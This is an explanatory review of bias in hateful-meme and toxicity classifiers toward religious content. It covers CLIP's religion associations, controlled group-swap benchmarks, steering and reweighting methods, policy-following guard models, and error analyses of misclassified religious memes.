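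The 70% accuracy doesn't show which kind of error the classifier makes more often. Suppose it makes 300 mistakes on a test set of 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes. It might wrongly flag 250 harmless memes and miss 50 hateful ones, a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 10%. Accuracy would also be 70% if it wrongly flagged 50 harmless memes and missed 250 hateful ones.

The figure also doesn't show that religious memes are harder to classify than others. That would take a comparison with secular memes of similar difficulty. Results on Facebook's test set can't serve as that comparison because the confounders make the set unusually hard.

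A collection focused on religious hate can create the shortcut that it might help researchers study. If most of the harmless examples are secular, a classifier can score well by detecting religion rather than hate. The same risk applies to Islam in *MIMIC* (Mustakim et al., 2024), which introduces a dataset and a classifier for anti-Muslim memes. The remedy is to include plenty of harmless memes about the same religions.

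### What CLIP places near religious images

A classifier can also inherit associations from the model it starts from. OpenAI trained CLIP, announced in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training moved each picture closer to its own caption and further from other captions in a shared embedding space. If web pictures of mosques often come with captions about attacks, CLIP will tend to place mosques near words about attacks, even though nobody labelled a mosque as violent.

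Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, measured such associations for religion. They collected 250 Flickr photographs for each of five religions and compared them with 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant words. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With A as the unpleasant words and B as the pleasant ones, each image w gets a score:

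s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A higher score means that the image lies closer to the unpleasant words. For two sets of images X and Y, such as Islam and Christianity, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A positive d means CLIP associates the first religion with unpleasant words more strongly than it does the second. Janghorbani and de Melo also ran the test with pleasant and unpleasant photographs in place of the words.

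| First religion | Second religion | d with words | d with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | Christianity | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Judaism | Christianity | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| Islam | Buddhism | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Judaism | Buddhism | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| Islam | Judaism | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Christianity | Buddhism | −0.75 | −0.35 |

The first four rows show very large effects. When the two sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2, because a wider gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation in the denominator. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1.72 means that a random image of Islam lies closer to the unpleasant words than a random image of Christianity about 99% of the time. For Islam and Judaism, the figure is about 63%. Christianity also had more favourable associations than Buddhism, though by a smaller margin, which makes its associations the most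 favourable of the four religions in the table.

The gaps are consistent but may be small. The words that CLIP matched most closely with images of Islam included "terrorist" (22.0 on the study's scale) but also "virtuous" (21.2). The effect size, d, is the difference in scores divided by their spread, so a small difference can produce a large d if nearly every image shows it.

Part of the Christian advantage may come from the word list. The closest matches for Christianity included "saint", "saintly" and "blessing", which are pleasant words but also Christian ones. CLIP may have matched a picture of a saint with "saint" because the word describes the picture. But the word list can't explain the result with photographs, where the gap was nearly as large.

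The Flickr images also differ in more than religion, which is a more serious problem. One set might have more crowds, poverty or conflict, and another more decorated interiors. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark of anti-Muslim bias in text models, criticises comparisons of this kind because they confuse topic with identity. It changes only a name, a word for a group or an item of clothing in the prompt. Janghorbani and de Melo's figures show how CLIP places typical photographs of each religion, but not whether the religious symbol itself causes the difference.

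Other models had the same general pattern. ALBEF and ViLT process pictures and text together, so Janghorbani and de Melo used each model's estimate of how likely a picture and a word were to match. The difference between Islam and Christianity was 0.37 for ALBEF and 0.45 for ViLT. These are differences in probability and are not comparable with d. Islam and colleagues built their classifier of anti-Muslim memes on ViLT, which has this measured association about Islam.

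All these models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the religion test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), ran association tests for race, gender and age on 131 versions of CLIP. The choice of training data predicted bias better than any other factor examined, and architecture made little difference. Models trained on data that had been filtered to improve performance tended to show more bias. The religion figures for one version of CLIP may therefore not hold for another trained on different data, and better performance is no reason to assume the association has gone.

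Evidence from newer vision-language models is mixed. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, showed 23 open models pictures of two people and asked loaded questions, such as which of a Christian and a Jew argues against scientific ideas. The picture never contained the answer, so the right response was "unknown". On average, models gave that response 29 percentage points less often with pictures than with the equivalent text. Yet religion and race were consistently among the categories where models did best. Across the categories with labelled stereotypes, when models chose a person, they chose the stereotypical one about 73% of the time.

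*Melange* tests whether a model declines to guess, which is a different skill from judging whether an image is hateful. Its images also show religion mostly through clothing and headwear, so the results don't extend to icons or places of worship.

### Units that respond to religion

Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). A neuron is a single unit of the network that produces a higher number for some inputs than for others. For each neuron, they found the pictures and printed words that raised its output most, and generated images to raise it further.

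Some units in CLIP responded to the symbols, buildings and texts of a particular religion. One responded to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. Another responded to printed words including "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this association was not limited to one unit, the researchers compared CLIP's full output for pictures of different words. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror".

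A meme classifier that uses CLIP's image encoder receives the caption as part of the picture, and CLIP can respond more strongly to printed words than to what the picture shows. When the researchers wrote "iPod" repeatedly over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. The word "Muslim" printed on a harmless photograph could therefore raise the output of the terrorism unit, even if the developers meant the encoder to handle only the photograph.

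Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP linked words in a non-Latin script to their meaning. The model recognised the script and responded with units for the matching region, and OpenAI reported that one "Middle East" unit was associated with terrorism. A classifier built on this version of CLIP might therefore treat a Quranic verse about mercy and an extremist slogan much alike when both are written in Arabic.

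Goh and colleagues point out that a model can have a unit for a sensitive topic without being prejudiced. They found one that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and suggest it might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. Whether the terrorism unit does harm depends on how much weight a classifier gives it and whether other units offset it. OpenAI expected the associations to persist in use, with or without further training, but gave no error rates for a moderation classifier.

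### From association to error

An association may cause classifier errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Janghorbani and de Melo's photographs have no policy labels and the test has no threshold, so it can't give a false positive rate. It also can't give a false negative rate, because it has no set of hateful religious images.

In text, researchers found only a weak link between biased associations in word representations and bias in the applications that use them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that earlier work had assumed this link without confirming it. According to *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), the 2020 study created word representations with different amounts of bias, used them in two applications in English and Spanish, and compared the association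 scores with the applications' bias. One measure of application bias was the gap in a hate speech detector's performance on tweets about men and women. In most cases, the association score didn't correlate with the application's bias.

The evidence for images is stronger, at least for models that are not trained further. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) scored photographs of faces for their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest phrases for each face and averaged how pleasant those phrases were. Across 114 analyses covering race and gender, the two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

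Some of that agreement is expected, since both measures come from the same similarities between pictures and text. But some image filters use these similarities too. An operator can use CLIP as a filter without further training by flagging any picture that lies closer to "extremist propaganda" than to "an ordinary photograph". In such a filter, CLIP's association between Islam and "extremist" would probably shift the scores of harmless Muslim images directly.

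Most meme classifiers are trained further on labelled examples, which can weaken the association, strengthen it or replace it with a shortcut from the new data. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues review earlier work in which the link between a model's bias before and after such training was inconsistent, and in which reducing a language model's bias beforehand did little to reduce discriminatory results. Janghorbani and de Melo cut the effect size for Islam and Christianity from 1.72 to 0.57, with little loss of accuracy, by removing 54 of the numbers that CLIP uses to represent each item, but the earlier work suggests that this may not reduce a hate classifier's errors at all.

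The direction of a model's religious bias can be hard to predict. Earlier researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in the family of text models that includes GPT-3.5-turbo. But when *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on loan applications, the model approved them more often when they said the applicant was Muslim than when they said the applicant was Jewish (by 5.7 percentage points) or Buddhist (by 4.2 points).

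An association between Muslims and terrorism could plausibly cause a classifier to under-flag memes as well as over-flag them. Suppose a classifier has learned from the confounders that a caption describing its picture is harmless. If its image model associates Muslims with the word "terrorist", the classifier may treat that word over a photograph of a Muslim man praying as a description and fail to flag the meme.

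## Experiments that change the group, the training or the rules

Researchers can test whether associations like these cause errors by changing one thing at a time, such as the group a meme names, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. They have also varied the classifier's training and the policy it applies.

### Why ordinary test sets cannot show a cause

Suppose a classifier misses 40% of allusive hateful memes and 10% of explicit ones, whichever group they attack. If 80% of the antisemitic memes in a test set are allusive, but only 20% of the misogynistic ones, the classifier will miss 34% of the antisemitic memes and 16% of the misogynistic ones. The whole gap comes from the different shares of allusive memes, even though the classifier appears to protect Jews less well than women.

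A controlled experiment rules out that explanation. Researchers write each meme once and make a copy for every group, so all groups get the same mix of memes. If the miss rates still differ by more than chance would explain, the change of group must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

The meme experiments take this design from *HateCheck*, a suite of text tests by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). It has 3,728 short English test cases, mostly built from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in for seven groups, with Muslims the only religious one. They chose 29 tests, each for one kind of content, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at charities and campaign groups. Eighteen kinds are hateful, such as threats and slurs, and the other eleven are harmless but resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes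 an insult to condemn it.

A test suite needs both hateful and harmless cases, because otherwise a classifier could score well by over-flagging or by flagging nothing. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, passed every neutral statement about a group but caught only 7.9% of the most explicit expressions of hatred. Google's Perspective caught 98.6% of those expressions but wrongly flagged 84.4% of the statements that quoted hate to condemn it.

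Text classifiers have improved much since then. When Wang and Song ran the suite on four language models in September 2026, each averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless cases. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 (about 16%) of the 173 statements that quoted hate to condemn it. These errors were spread evenly across the groups.

Wang and Song measured bias within each template. Let e be 1 if the model misjudges a group's version of a sentence and 0 if it judges it correctly. Then

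excess error for a group = average over templates of (e for that group − average e for the other six groups)

An excess error of 5 percentage points on hateful templates means that the model misses attacks on one group 5 points more often than identical attacks on the others. Two models had the gaps already noted for women, but no model's excess miss rate for Muslims differed detectably from zero. This is well-controlled evidence against bias in how the models treat attacks on a religious group, though it covers only short English sentences and four models from Chinese companies.

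Experiments that swap one group for another need templates that mean the same thing for every group. "[Group] are vermin" works for any group, but a joke about serving pork at a wedding insults Muslims or Jews and makes no sense as an attack on women. These experiments therefore tend to leave out attacks on a faith's food, rites and symbols, which are the attacks most likely to use religious imagery.

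### The same meme for ten groups

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, applied the design to memes. They considered about 800 templates, kept 500 and made ten versions of each, one each for Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. The resulting 5,000 memes use 25 rhetorical devices. Some hateful memes disguise an insult as sympathy, hide it in an equation or include the claim that it is "opposite day". Some harmless ones answer hate with counterspeech or ironic praise. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

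All ten versions of a meme in FBHM share one base image, and the published examples differ in the group that the caption names. The experiment can therefore test whether the word "Muslims" on a picture changes a classifier's answer, but not whether a mosque, a cross or a turban does. Words printed on an image can have a large effect, as they do for CLIP, but FBHM gives only indirect evidence about religious imagery.

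The models did badly on FBHM. Qwen-3, an open vision-language model that Bhaskar and colleagues had tuned on the Hateful Memes dataset, had a macro-F1 score of 74.05 on that dataset's test set and 45.53 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini, which they used without tuning, scored 73.62 and 50.23.

### What a macro-F1 of 45 means

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

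Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful items and the F1 for harmless ones, so a classifier can't score well by getting only the larger class right. In FBHM's test set, 3,000 of the 4,500 memes are hateful. A classifier that flags every meme as hateful would have an accuracy of 66.7%. Its precision on the hateful class would be 66.7% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 80. It would never label anything harmless, so its F1 for that class would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 40.

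Before any tuning, Pixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, came very close to those figures, with an accuracy of 65.38% and a macro-F1 of 41.53. The error analysis by Bhaskar and colleagues covers Qwen-3 and two OpenAI models but not Pixtral, but accuracy and macro-F1 together determine both error rates when the class sizes are known and the model always picks one of the two labels. On that basis, Pixtral must have flagged about 97% of the hateful memes and 98% of the harmless ones.

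The same calculation works for the other models. The last two columns below come from it.

| Classifier on FBHM | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 66.7% | 40.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 48.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Pixtral, untuned | 65.4% | 41.5 | 98% | 3% |
| Qwen-3, tuned on Hateful Memes | 54.8% | 45.5 | 80% | 28% |
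| GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 50.2 | 73% | 26% |
| Tuned Qwen-3 with steering | 77.8% | 74.5 | 38% | 14% |

Without steering, all three models flagged many harmless memes as hateful. The tuned Qwen-3 flagged 80% of the harmless memes and only 72% of the hateful ones, which is worse than chance. This can happen because many harmless memes in FBHM use hostile words to criticise hate, while many hateful ones use polite words. Memes with distorted lettering were the largest group of false alarms. Counterspeech was another common group, which could affect a Muslim organisation that posts memes against anti-Muslim hatred.

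Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned shortcuts from existing datasets, such as biases about particular communities, instead of real reasoning. The fall in scores is weak evidence for that, because FBHM differs from Hateful Memes in its pictures, devices, annotators and share of hateful memes, and any of these differences could have contributed to the fall. Qwen-3 also scored 45.99 on FBHM before any tuning, almost the same as afterwards, so training on Hateful Memes didn't help but can't have caused its low score.

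Bhaskar and colleagues chart Qwen-3's macro-F1 for each group in FBHM but don't publish exact scores for Muslims or Jews. When the prompt included 32 labelled examples, the scores were mostly between 40 and 50. With steering, they were between 70 and 80 for all ten groups, so the scores for Muslims or Jews could still differ from those for other groups by several points, but not by a very large amount.

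Like accuracy, macro-F1 can be similar for classifiers that make opposite errors. The steered Qwen-3 has a false positive rate of 38% and a false negative rate of 14%, but rates of 15% and 29% would produce almost the same score. Researchers with access to the dataset could check for this by calculating both error rates for each group.

### Steering a model without retraining it

A vision-language model processes an image and its text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Steering adds a learned list of numbers to each layer's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. For each layer,

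h′ = h + c × α × v

Here h is the layer's normal output, v is the learned list (the steering vector), α is a learned strength for that layer and c is an overall strength that the operator chooses afterwards.

Bhaskar and colleagues learned the vectors from 500 FBHM memes, all ten versions of 50 base memes. They trained the vectors to match the answer the ordinary model gives after seeing 32 labelled examples and, at the same time, to produce the correct label. The vectors then replace the examples, so prompts stay short. The method learns about 131,000 numbers, compared with 29.4 million for the conventional fine-tuning the researchers tried.

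Steering raised the tuned Qwen-3's macro-F1 from 45.53 to 74.46. Conventional fine-tuning on the same 500 memes reached only 46.34, and putting 32 examples in the prompt reached 49.11. Both of Qwen-3's error rates roughly halved, so steering made the model better at separating hateful from harmless memes, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Pixtral improved less, from 41.53 to 58.08, and its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 63.2%, so the steering would look like a failure if judged by accuracy alone. Before steering, Pixtral flagged nearly everything. Steering reduced its false positive rate from 98% to about 58% but raised its miss rate from 3% to about 26%.

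The gains may be smaller on a real platform. The test used different base memes from the training, but the same four people had made them with the same 25 devices, so the vectors may have learned features specific to FBHM's counterspeech. The tuned Qwen-3's score on Hateful Memes rose slightly, to 75.98, but Bhaskar and colleagues chose the overall strength c separately for each dataset, whereas a platform would have to choose one setting for everything people upload. Steering also requires access to a model's internal layers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. The classifier also still flags 38% of harmless memes, which is far too many for it to delete memes automatically.

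Bhaskar and colleagues also masked parts of 200 memes to see what drove a steered Qwen-3's decisions. Of 50 false alarms, only two depended on the words alone, and in 31 no single mask changed the answer. This suggests a group's printed name was rarely the only trigger. But the standard prompt also includes the caption as typed text, so masking the picture may not have hidden the name from the model.

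### Changing the weight of training examples

During training, a developer can instead try to remove a shortcut, such as treating the word "Muslim" as a warning sign. Reweighting makes errors on chosen examples count for more. If a mistake on a harmless comment about Muslims counts as much as twenty ordinary mistakes, relying on that word no longer lowers the classifier's total weighted error.

In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts*, Hasan tested reweighting on a large public set of comments labelled for toxicity. The abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, reports a tenfold disparity in false positives for Muslim-related comments before the change. Reweighting cut the false positive rate for these comments from 0.0273 to 0.0015, or from about 27 in every 1,000 harmless comments to one or two.

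The abstract doesn't give a rate for missed toxicity, so we can't judge the gain. A classifier that never flagged comments about Muslims would have a false positive rate of zero for those comments, but it would also miss every attack on Muslims.

Another experiment on the same data shows what the cost might be. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 of the comments, first normally and then with weights. Each comment's weight was

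w = N / (G × n)

where N is the number of comments, G is the number of groups and n is the size of the comment's own group. A group combines an identity with a label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. With 20 groups, for example, a comment from a group of 400 would get a weight of 20, and one from a group of 40,000 would get 0.2.

Surana then used the AUC measures that Borkan and colleagues had proposed. The AUC for separating harmless comments that mention Muslims from toxic comments that mention no identity rose from 0.823 to 0.910, so reweighting made the model less likely to score harmless comments about Muslims too high. But for every group with enough data to measure, toxic comments that mention the group became harder to tell from harmless comments that don't. For Christians, that AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.831. The test set had fewer than 50 toxic comments about Muslims,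 too few for a reliable figure.

If comments about Muslims followed the same pattern, reweighting would have made the classifier miss more abuse of Muslims. The AUC within each group stayed about the same, so reweighting had lowered scores without better separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

Even the reduction in false alarms depends on the threshold. The average score of harmless comments about Muslims fell from 0.147 to 0.082, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 5.4%, or from one comment to eleven in a sample of about 200. A platform that automatically deleted everything above 0.9 would have removed more of these comments after the correction than before. Hasan's single false positive rate cannot show such a reversal.

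Leaving uncertain cases to people may work better than reweighting. Surana's original classifier had an error rate 9.3 percentage points higher on comments about Muslims than on comments that mention no identity. Reweighting cut the gap to 6.9 points. When the original classifier instead skipped the 20% of comments it was least confident about, the gap on the rest fell to 0.8 points. The gap rose to 3.7 points when it skipped 30%, so the exact figures are unstable, and the method worked much less well for comments about White people.

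### Changing the policy

Rewriting a vision-language guard's policy can fix errors on religious images only if the guard follows the new text. Piao and colleagues tested whether guards do this by changing the rules while keeping the images fixed. They took about 60 unsafe images and used Google's Nano Banana image editor to make a safe twin of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled all the images under five policies.

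Google's Gemini model wrote the policies, which range from very permissive to zero tolerance. Piao and colleagues print them in full, and several include rules that affect religious images.

| Policy | Rules that affect religious images |
|---|---|
| L1, permissive | Allows uses of religious symbols that some might find blasphemous |
| L2, low strictness | Allows the swastika in a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain context; bans the Ku Klux Klan's cross emblem as a show of allegiance |
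| L3, moderate | Has no rule on religion; allows nudity in classical art |
| L4, high strictness | Bans mockery of widely practised cultural traditions |
| L5, zero tolerance | Bans satirical, commercial or disrespectful use of the cross, crescent or sacred star; bans nudity even in art |

A cartoon that uses a cross to mock a bishop is acceptable under L1 but violates L5. The same is true of an advertisement for crucifixes if L1 and L5 are read literally. None of the test images violates L1, while 59% violate L5.

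The table gives some of the models' F1 scores for unsafe images, except under L1, where it gives accuracy because every image is safe.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B, a general model | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| QwenGuard-7B, a specialised guard | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
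| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Piao and colleagues on edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

Llama Guard passed every image under L1 and caught no violations under three of the other four policies. GLM-4V-9B flagged every image under a policy that allowed them all. QwenGuard had scored 84.6 on a benchmark that uses the same policy it was trained on, but here it did worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL under all five policies.

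The scores under L5 look better than they are. Because 59% of images violate the policy, a guard that flags every image would get an F1 of about 74, and none of these models reached that.

Piao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on one policy at a time and tested it on the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning on L1, it treated every image as safe and scored 0 under all four stricter policies. After fine-tuning on L5, it scored 84.4 under L5, but under L1 it wrongly flagged 59% of the images, up from 53% before training. A guard trained on a strict religious platform's policy could therefore wrongly flag more images on a platform with looser rules.

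SafeGuard-VL, the proposed remedy, trains a model in two stages. The model first learns to describe what is harmful in about 100,000 images, without judging them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correctly judging an image under a stated policy. On UnsafeBench, a test set with one fixed policy, this training raised the overall score from 41.7 to 72.2 and the score for hateful images from 24.5 to 50.6.

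Most of that gain in recognising harm under familiar rules did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. On the five-policy test, the best version that Piao and colleagues report scored 49.43 overall, against 48.68 for the untrained model, and did slightly worse than the untrained model under L5. That version skipped the first stage and learned from edited image pairs. A version trained without the edited pairs scored 45.59.

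These experiments don't isolate religion. L5 bans kissing, gambling and secular politics as well as blasphemy, and Piao and colleagues give no separate score for images with religious symbols. The experiments do show that an operator who adds an exemption for sacred art should test whether the guard applies it.

A policy's wording can also do unexpected harm. In a second experiment, Wang and Song gave their four text models a definition of hate speech that listed religion and sex among the protected characteristics but left out immigration status. One model, Hy4 Preview, had already missed attacks on immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than identical attacks on other groups. With the definition in the prompt, that gap grew to 6.7 points, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. The definition covered women, but the gap for them fell only from 8.3 to 6.7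 points, which could be due to chance. A policy that named protected religions one by one might similarly weaken protection for followers of any religion it left out.

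## What misclassified religious memes show

Error analysis, unlike a controlled experiment, starts from individual mistakes and looks for their causes. Researchers examine the memes that a model misclassified, trace a classification to particular words or parts of the image, or read the model's written explanations. The published examples include memes about Islam, Judaism and Christianity, and are among the few direct observations of classifiers failing on religious content. They can suggest what goes wrong but can't show how often it happens.

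### Why examples cannot give a rate

Error analysis can't give a false positive rate, whether researchers sort the errors by hand or group them with software, because it leaves out the acceptable items that the classifier allowed. Researchers also tend to publish the mistakes that best illustrate a pattern.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, half of them hateful. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when the study came out in August 2026. LLaVA-7B, an open model, missed 62% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones when its prompt contained only instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku also missed hateful memes more often than it flagged harmless ones, at 54% and 33%, when its prompt included three labelled memes as well. In one printed example,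 two models flagged a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish". The paper doesn't break down its error rates by topic, so the models may wrongly flag harmless memes that mention Jews more or less often than other harmless memes.

A model's classification of a meme can also depend on the prompt. Given only instructions, LLaVA-7B classified a joke about the Holocaust as hateful and mentioned the Nazi soldiers in the picture. When the prompt included three labelled memes, it mentioned only people "possibly from a past era" and classified the same joke as harmless. Reporting only one of these answers would give a false impression of how the model treats antisemitic memes.

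A percentage can mislead if it covers only the errors. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) examined harmless memes that T5-large, a model that reads only the caption, had mistaken for implicit hate, meaning hate without openly hateful words. About 95.8% of these memes contained the name of a group or a hate-related word. That doesn't prove the words caused the errors, because the paper doesn't report what share of all harmless memes contained such words. If the share was also 95.8%, the model made this error equally often on memes with and without such words. If it was 60%, the model made the error about 15 times as often on memes with such a word as on memes without one.

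### False alarms over words and names

*On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* gives the best-documented false alarm about Islam. VisualBERT, trained on the Hateful Memes dataset, wrongly flagged a meme captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The researchers used Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a "hateful" or "harmless" classification, and concluded that the model was biased against the word "Islamic". They also checked the attention weights, which control how much information passes between each word and each region of the picture. "Islamic" had only weak links to the picture, so they attributed the bias to the text alone. In another false alarm, a joke about ordering a dishwasher, the key words had strong links to the woman in the picture.

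"Islamic" may not have been the only trigger. A common slur accuses Muslim men of having sex with goats, and the same study found that VisualBERT linked the word "goat" to the Muslim men pictured in a hateful meme based on this slur. The harmless caption contains both "goat" and "Islamic", so the model may have reacted to the pair. Replacing one word at a time would test this, but the study doesn't report doing so.

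The picture still had a large influence on VisualBERT overall. The researchers measured how sensitive the model's classification was to each input, and the average was 7.7 for the picture and 3.0 for the text. But their measure sums over 100 image regions and only about 14 words per meme, which may account for some of the difference.

The evidence for the "Jewish" meme comes from the models' written explanations. LLaVA-7B's explanation referred to "a derogatory statement towards a person based on their religion", and Claude 3 Haiku's to stereotypical and offensive language about a religious or ethnic group. Neither explanation quoted any offensive words. Chowdhury and colleagues, who considered the meme neutral, concluded that the word "Jewish" had triggered the decision almost by itself. This is plausible, but a model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its decision,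 and here too the researchers didn't try replacing the word.

Nandi and colleagues report another false alarm, in which one of their classifiers, SAFE-MEME-H, flagged a meme that remembered Anne Frank as "a symbol of hope during difficult times". The classifier writes a description of the picture, classifies the meme as hateful or not, and then labels any hate as explicit or implicit. They attribute the error to the training data, in which Anne Frank appeared often in hateful memes. The trigger was probably her name in the caption, since the classifier's description mentioned only a woman in a white hat and robe. But the classifier also receives the picture itself, so her photograph could have been the trigger.

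The explanation fits what researchers know about shortcuts, but SAFE-MEME-H might have made this error even without Anne Frank's name, since it labelled about 68% of the harmless memes in its main test set as hateful. To show that the name made a difference, Nandi and colleagues would have to compare harmless memes that mention her with similar ones that don't.

SAFE-MEME-H also seemed to follow the label frequencies in its training data when classifying hate as explicit or implicit. It correctly flagged a meme that welcomed a Muslim's death as one fewer bomber, but it classified the hate as explicit when the correct label was implicit. Hate against Muslims was more often explicit in the training data. The model made the reverse mistake on a meme about Black people, who were more often the targets of implicit hate.

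### Missed attacks and disputed labels

*Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptHate, a classifier that replaces a meme's picture with words. One program captions the picture, and others list the people and things in it. A language model then receives the caption and lists along with the meme's text, and completes the sentence "It was ..." with "good" or "bad".

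PromptHate failed to flag a meme that shows the crucifixion with the words "the original scarecrow", which the dataset labels as hateful towards a religion. The automatic caption described a crucified "builder", but the tags named Jesus and the Resurrection, so the model had the information it needed to identify the figure. According to Cao and colleagues, it failed to infer that the joke reduces Jesus to an object hung up to frighten birds.

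That label is open to dispute. The joke mocks a sacred figure without mentioning Christians, so a moderator applying Meta's distinction between people and beliefs could reasonably allow it. PromptHate's answer would then be correct. A test set that counts many such jokes as hate would overstate how often classifiers miss attacks on Christians.

A classifier can correctly identify the group a meme targets and still miss the attack. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced DisMultiHate, which is designed to identify whom a meme is about and use that to classify it. For one hateful meme, whose caption claims that someone is a man's wife and not his daughter, it correctly identified a Muslim woman as the target but classified the meme as harmless. No single word or object in the meme signalled hate. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained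 PromptHate to identify the target as well as detect hate. It recognised that one hateful meme was about religion but still misclassified it, and its accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset fell slightly, from 73.0% to 71.4%.

DisMultiHate also flagged a meme about a priest that the dataset labels harmless. In the meme, a bartender offers something nice and 12 years old, and the joke appears to depend on whether that means a whisky or a child. The model identified Catholics as the target. After a closer look, Lee and colleagues judged that the meme discriminated against Catholics and priests. If they are right, the label was wrong and the evaluation counted a correct flag as a false alarm. Others could defend the label, because the joke may be aimed at an occupation or at the Church's record on abuse.

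A few wrong labels can greatly distort an error rate. Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 200 memes about clergy, 100 labeled harmless and 100 labeled hateful. The classifier flags 12 of the memes labeled harmless and misses 30 of those labeled hateful. Reviewers then find that 8 of the 12 apparent false alarms are hateful.

| Labels used | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
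| Original labels | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| After a review of the 12 flagged memes | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 30 of 108 (27.8%) |
| After a review of all 100 "harmless" memes | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 35 of 113 (31.0%) |

The second row overstates the classifier's performance. Reviewers who check only the false alarms can reclassify them as correct flags, but they will never find hateful memes that were labeled harmless in the dataset and that the classifier also missed. The last row is based on the assumption that there were five of these. The scarecrow joke shows that memes labeled hateful in the dataset need checking too.

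If annotators make more mistakes on jokes about clergy than on other memes, a classifier could appear to over-flag clergy when it doesn't. However, mislabelling isn't confined to religion. Lee and colleagues found that the dataset labels similar memes of a running Black man inconsistently, and Cao and colleagues found that it labels a meme containing a racial slur as harmless.

### When the verdict is right but the reason is wrong

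Reviewing only misclassified memes misses cases where a model gives the right label for a false reason. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme, but its explanation relied on a phrase that did not appear in the meme. A moderator who relied on that explanation could tell the user something false about the post.

In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that write an explanation before giving a verdict. They found that the explanations often named the wrong rule or target, which led to wrong verdicts. Their remedy is to train the model much as human moderators are trained. The model first learns the written rules, then practises naming targets and types of attack, and only later practises simple verdicts of hateful or harmless.

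Their training also rewards explanations that lead to a confident, correct verdict. If q is the probability that the model gives to "hateful" after writing its explanation, its uncertainty is

H = −[q × log q + (1 − q) × log(1 − q)]

H is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.06 when q is 0.99. A correct verdict earns the full confidence reward when H is 0.1 or less, while an equally confident wrong verdict gets a penalty. Together, the changes raised F1 by up to 15% over a standard form of reinforcement learning. But the confidence reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, so an explanation that includes an invented slur can still earn it in full if the verdict is right.

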